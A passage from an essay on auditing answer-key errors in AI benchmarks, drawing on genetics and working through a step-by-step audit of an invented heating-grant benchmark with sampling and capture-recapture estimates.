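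This is weaker support for the original ranking than it seems, because all 12 models had missed 65 of the 125 questions. Removing those 65 raises every score without changing the order, so only the other 60, about 2% of the test, could have affected the ranking. For a model at 86.83%, dropping the 65 from the 3,076 questions raises its score to 88.7%, which accounts for more than half of the reported gain.

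*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing a fast model, Jev, with models that had to stop reasoning early. Jev led by an average of 4.1 points on all questions, and by 4.4 points when the paper excluded 140 questions on which the models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key. In both cases, Jev was clearly more accurate in 21 pairings and clearly less accurate in none. The paper does not treat the 140 questions as errors in the key. Of three questions checked by hand in another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, one had independent evidence that the key was wrong, one was ambiguous and one repeated a wrong option.

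Faulty items are more likely to distort rankings when some models pass them and others fail for reasons unrelated to ability than when every model fails. In SWE-bench Verified, a model that remembers a project's release notes scores higher than one that programs equally well but doesn't remember them. An audit that looks only for items every model fails will miss these faults.

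## Carrying the audit practices of genetics over to AI evaluation

Audits that start from models' mistakes miss the errors that models share. Geneticists had a similar problem while they tested mostly patients, and they solved it by counting variants in the general population. That addressed only one reason why errors last. The histories of the two fields suggest five, and each needs a different check.

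| Why errors last | In genetics | In AI evaluation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or sources are missing | No controls known to have African ancestry | Document pages from tobacco lawsuits only | Test on people or sources left out |
| Later work copies labels | HGMD repeated claims from papers | New benchmarks reused old answer keys | Trace each label to its origin |
| Systems learn the labels that test them | Predictors trained on clinical labels | Classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP | Use evidence with a separate origin |
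| Reviewing data brings little reward | Submitters rarely revised old ClinVar entries | Dataset pages left known faults blank | Fund and credit reviews |
| Users want comparable scores | Little counterpart | Researchers kept using the old German credit data | Release versions and report both scores |

### People and sources left out

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who build AI for uses such as medicine, lending and wildlife protection. One team in India had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. When patrollers disputed the predicted locations, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. A test set drawn from the same records would have had the same gap, so a good score on it would not have revealed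 the problem.

Evaluators can look for such gaps by collecting a small test set from people or sources that the original collection left out. The auditors of RVL-CDIP collected 1,002 outside pages. They also tested models that had not been trained on the benchmark, to check whether the new pages were simply harder.

### Copied labels

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. For 7.7%, another benchmark was the only source. Copying makes a wrong label look well supported because several benchmarks then agree on it, just as HGMD and the heart-gene papers agreed.

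Errors can also spread within a single benchmark. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. One of them, OpenExempt, tests whether models can work out how much of a debtor's property is safe from creditors. In one case, its program calculated that one provision could protect at most $4,450 of an $8,200 car, and a later task gives models this figure as a solved step. Yet the recorded final answer to that task treats the whole car as protected under the same provision.

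To see whether such figures mislead models, Xiao and Cai tested three models on 69 cases from OpenExempt, with a modified question and some added assumptions. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered acceptably in 50 cases when given the original figures, in 68 when given recalculated ones and in all 69 when given none. The original figures affected the other two models much less.

Auditors can stop this copying only if they can find out where a label came from. *Are We Done with MMLU?* notes that MMLU's errors are hard to trace because its builders documented little of the annotation procedure.

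### Checks that repeat the error

A system trained on faulty labels is a poor check on them, and so is the program that calculated them. RuleArena Tax, another of the nine benchmarks, has 300 tax cases whose recorded answers come from a program. The tax form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative, but the program doesn't replace negative results with zero. In one case it calculates 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and carries that number forward, so the recorded answer is a refund of $387. With zero entered instead, the taxpayer owes $703.

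Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 answers. Xiao and Cai found the fault by comparing the program with the text of the form. Rerunning the original program would not have exposed it, because the program produces the same wrong answers every time.

A flawed program can still produce a correct answer. In one DeonticBench case, a taxpayer should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her dependent father, for a total of $4,000. The benchmark's program counts the father twice and leaves out the taxpayer, which gives the same total. Someone who checked only the total would miss these two mistakes, which could produce a wrong total for another family.

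Xiao and Cai chose the audit's benchmarks and many of its cases deliberately, and used AI models rather than specialists in tax or law to help read them. Their findings document particular faults but can't be used to estimate an error rate for such benchmarks.

### Little reward for checking data

Sambasivan and colleagues found that 92% of the people they interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a data problem caused further trouble later in a project. The most severe cascades took two to three years to appear. Participants said that work on models brought publications, prestige and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and rarely rewarded. Some clients expected high accuracy but would not pay for good data.

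About a fifth of the participants (20.8%) described problems caused by poor documentation, which they mostly discovered by chance while looking through individual records. Lacking direct measures of data quality, practitioners often relied on the accuracy of the finished model. That measure can stay high when the model has learned the same errors as its test labels. (The 92% describes people recruited partly through professional networks, and is not an estimate for the whole industry.)

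In genetics, public money pays for ClinGen's expert panels, and ClinVar shows who submitted each classification. AI conferences have begun to reward data work too. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) welcome a new track for papers on datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, a leading conference. But they doubt that such incentives alone will widen the range of datasets in use, because a few well-resourced institutions produce most benchmarks. Rewarding new datasets also does little to correct old ones that thousands of people still use.

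### The wish to keep scores comparable

Koch and colleagues used a public catalogue of machine-learning papers to measure how strongly research concentrates on a few datasets. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median reached 0.60 by 2020, and concentration increased from 2015, though less clearly in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses in the catalogue.

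More recent evidence comes from narrower fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers and found that researchers used relatively few datasets very often. *LAND* (2026), a survey of brain-inspired computing research, found that the median paper cited only about one dataset. Neither result shows whether concentration has continued to increase in machine learning as a whole.

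Sharing a benchmark lets researchers compare results directly and spares small groups the cost of building their own. But a researcher who adopts a correction alone can no longer compare new scores with those in earlier papers. Genetic laboratories do not have this problem, since a patient's report need not be comparable with last year's reports.

Guo recommends that developers report accuracy on corrected labels next to the original number. Reporting both keeps results comparable with earlier ones and lets readers see how much of a difference comes from the labels. It also removes most of the reason to keep using only the faulty version.

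### Steps 1 to 3: origins, outside facts and new sources

An invented benchmark of 4,000 cases can show how these checks fit together. Each case describes a household applying for a heating grant and has a recorded answer of "grant" or "refuse".

In step 1, the auditors trace the labels and write down the labelling rule. They find that 3,000 labels are decisions by caseworkers in one city. The other 1,000 come from an older benchmark, whose builders calculated them with a program. Nobody recorded whether the labels were meant to show what caseworkers would decide or what the regulations require, so the auditors choose the regulations. They will call a label wrong if it contradicts the regulations on the facts given, and will mark a case "undetermined" if those facts do not settle the answer. They leave all labels unchanged until the end so that every estimate refers to the same benchmark.

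Step 2 is to find an outside fact that correct labels must satisfy. Geneticists used the prevalence of a disease. Here, the income limit rises with household size, so an extra child without income cannot make a household ineligible for the grant. The auditors find 30 separate pairs of cases that differ only by such a child, where the labels give the grant to the smaller household but not the larger one. At least one label in each pair must be wrong, so the benchmark has at least 30 errors. It turns out that the program is missing the income limit for households of seven or more and refuses them all, which has produced 45 wrong labels.

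Xiao and Cai applied a check of this kind to PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's recorded actions broke a policy. Identical cases should have the same label, but in one version of the test set, 60 groups of identical cases included both labels. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same text must contradict at least 61 of the labels in these groups. As with disease prevalence, the check proves that something is wrong without showing which entries to change. The original cases might also have differed in details that the summaries of the agent's actions left out.

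Step 3 is to test the models on cases from people or sources that the benchmark left out. The auditors collect 200 cases from rural offices and label them by the written rule. Five models that scored 94% to 96% on the benchmark score about 80% on these cases. They mostly err by refusing farmers and other self-employed people who sent tax returns instead of payslips. Either document is enough under the regulations, but the city's caseworkers had insisted on payslips, and the models had learned to do the same.

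### Step 4: blind review of a random sample

The auditors now know two causes of error but not how many labels are wrong. They draw 300 of the 4,000 cases at random before looking at any model's answers. The sample has to include cases where every model's answer matches the key, because any errors the models share with the key would be among them. Two reviewers judge each case from the regulations, without seeing the recorded answer or each other's judgement.

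Blind review matters because an explanation can influence a reviewer even when it is wrong. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes audits of numbers that AI agents had written into research papers. In an early audit, the auditors could read the agents' instructions for calculating each number. Blind auditors later re-examined the contested cases without those instructions and disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported in the early audit. These cases were already in dispute, so the share of disagreements would probably be lower in a random sample.

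The reviewers of the heating-grant cases find 15 wrong labels among the 300, or 5%, which suggests about 200 in the whole benchmark. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 8%, or 120 to 320 labels. In nine of the 15 cases, every model had given the same wrong answer as the label, and all nine applicants were self-employed and had no payslips.

A sample with no errors at all would still leave some doubt. If a share e of labels is wrong, the chance of drawing n items without finding an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

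e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An error-free sample of 300 therefore shows with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the labels are wrong, which would still allow 40 errors among 4,000.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used this rule to check its reference answers. The evidence contradicted none of the 1,500 answers sampled, so the upper limit on the error rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. But for 12.1% of them, the sentence used as evidence did not fully settle the answer. Excluding those answers leaves about 1,320 and raises the limit to 0.23%.

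The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(dn). With 300 items, reviewers who catch half the errors can therefore rule out only rates above 2%. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) warns that the expense of correcting a sample perfectly may outweigh the benefit of knowing how clean the data are.

### Step 5: a second detector

Two further searches cover all 4,000 cases. In the first, people review every case where several models contradict the label. In the second, a model from another company examines each recorded answer, and people check its objections. The first search finds 60 confirmed errors and the second finds 48, including 36 that the first also found.

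The overlap gives an estimate of the total, as it did for the wrong answer keys in MMLU. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimate is

n₁n₂/m = 60 × 48/36 = 80.

The Danish biologist Petersen devised this method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord. Webster and Kemp (2012) point out in *Estimating Omissions from Searches* that it works for any search by two or more people for a finite number of items. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

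Small overlaps make the result imprecise. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), two automatic searches for a certain kind of betting market found 49 and 56, with 30 in common. The formula, adjusted for small samples, gives about 91 in all, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The interval accounts for chance but not for any similarity between the searches.

Only confirmed errors should enter the formula. Suppose the second search had also raised 12 false alarms that the first did not, and the auditors had counted them. Then n₂ would be 60, and the estimate would rise from 80 to 100. The estimate is also too high when the errors found by one search are less likely than the rest to be found by the other. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes both effects.

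### Why the second estimate is too low

The random sample suggests about 200 errors, while the two searches suggest 80. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since even the lower end of the sample's range is 120. Both searches depend on models that have learned the payslip requirement, so neither can find the errors that requirement caused.

Let N be the number of errors, and let b be the share that neither search can find. Suppose the searches find the remaining errors independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. On average, n₁ = p₁(1 − b)N, n₂ = p₂(1 − b)N and m = p₁p₂(1 − b)N. The estimate is then

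n₁n₂/m = (1 − b)N.

It counts only the errors that the searches could find. With N = 200 and b = 60%, it gives 80, however good the searches are at finding the rest.

Epidemiologists encounter the same problem when they combine lists of patients. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that hospital doctors often both record a diagnosis and report it to other registers. A case missing from one list is therefore more likely to be missing from the other, and the estimated total is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, which helps to detect this dependence. However, adding a third model would not help if it handled payslips the same way as the first two.

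*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) measured errors that four language models shared when searching company reports for debt covenants, which are conditions that borrowers must meet. Among reports where all four models found no stated threshold, an estimated 5.2% did contain one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). Because the models all answered "none" for each of these reports, no measure of agreement could have separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

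Models also disagree with answer keys on the same items far more often than independent judges would. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the recorded answer on 38 items of one language test. Independent errors at the same rates would produce fewer than one such item. The result does not prove that the models share a misconception, since some items may be harder than others.

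The estimate can still work if one of the two searches finds every kind of error equally well. Suppose the auditors replace the second search with a simple program written directly from the regulations. It finds 170 wrong labels, including 54 of the 60 from the first search, so the estimate is 60 × 170/54 ≈ 189, close to the result from the random sample. The program did not learn from the caseworkers' decisions, so it finds payslip errors about as readily as others. A blind random sample has the same advantage because it is equally likely to include any error.

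### Steps 6 and 7: publish the evidence and rescore

Knowing that cases with self-employed applicants are a problem, the auditors read all of them and find 115 wrong labels. The two model-based searches found another 72 between them, and the faulty program accounts for three more, for a total of 190. After correcting these, the auditors review a fresh random sample of 300 and find no errors. The remaining error rate is therefore probably below 1%.

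Step 6 is to publish the evidence for each item. The new release has a version number and gives the old answer, the new answer, the regulation that applies and the reviewers' reasons. Undetermined cases keep that label so that readers don't mistake them for confirmed answers. *From Small to Large* follows part of this practice by releasing its disputed medical questions with both AI reviewers' reasons, so that doctors can check them.

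Step 7 is to rescore old systems and notify users. With only two possible answers, a system loses a point for each wrong label it had matched and gains one for each it had contradicted. Suppose the best model had matched 3,840 of the 4,000 original labels (96.0%), including 130 of the 190 wrong ones. Its corrected score is

3,840 − 130 + 60 = 3,770, or 94.3%.

The simple program had matched 3,700 labels (92.5%), including only 20 of the wrong ones. Its score rises to 3,700 − 20 + 170 = 3,850 (96.3%), so it now beats the model that had looked clearly better.

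Xiao and Cai rescored real models' existing answers in this way. Restoring the zero in RuleArena Tax raised the scores of all three models and shrank Haiku's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 cases to four, but did not change the models' order. The effect was far larger in a set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, where the grading program deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. The program also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 per model to between 87 and 91, and changed which model came first.

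Auditors can rescore systems' saved answers after correcting a recorded answer or a grading program, because the question stays the same, but adding a missing rule to the question creates a new task that every system has to answer again. Xiao and Cai's release separates these two kinds of revision from each other and from unresolved cases.

Notifying users means contacting the developers who reported scores and the builders of benchmarks that copied the items. Genetic laboratories have a harder task when they must reach families years after a test. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) points out that in machine learning, withdrawing datasets has received far less attention than creating them.

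### Where the comparison fails

Many AI labels depend on what people agree to count as correct, whereas the genetic variant MYBPC3 G278E either causes heart disease or does not, whatever geneticists call it. In RuleArena's airline cases, the model must calculate the total cost of a trip, but the rules do not specify which of a passenger's bags get the free allowance. In one case, the cost is $1,019 or $949 depending on which bags get it, and the benchmark accepts only the lower figure. An auditor can add a rule that passengers pay the lowest possible price, but no outside fact makes that the correct reading of the original question.

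Labels for qualities such as "harmlessness" are even harder to audit. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. A benchmark of harmless answers also has no equivalent of a known disease prevalence to check its labels against. Auditors can check whether labels follow the published definition, but someone who rejects the definition has no reason to accept the result.

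Disagreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence of error in AI evaluation than in genetics. When laboratories classify the same variant as pathogenic and benign, at least one of them is wrong, and better evidence may show which. But some AI benchmarks test policies that deliberately leave a decision to the person handling the case, so two careful reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. Forcing them to agree would create a label error. A better benchmark would accept every permitted answer or record how many reviewers chose each one.

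ClinVar has to be public because doctors look up its entries. A benchmark can lose its value if its answers are public, since developers may train on them deliberately or collect them by accident from the web. This risk is real, as models know published fixes in SWE-bench Verified. But if the answers are private, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them, and FrontierMath's private problems went years without a full correction. One compromise is to give independent auditors access to the whole test and publish the evidence only for items that will no longer count towards scores. Readers would have to trust the auditors about the rest.

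Truong points out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that full review is often too expensive. Reviewing all of MMLU would take specialists in dozens of subjects. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every heating-grant case, a sample of 300 takes 100 hours of work and all 4,000 cases take more than 1,300.

Automatic screens can direct this work to the records most likely to be wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) screened AI responses that people had rated for helpfulness, selecting pairs of similar responses with very different ratings. An AI reviewer found real contradictions in 18 of the 70 selected pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. The screen made the search several times as efficient, but it had not flagged the records behind the four contradictions in the control group.
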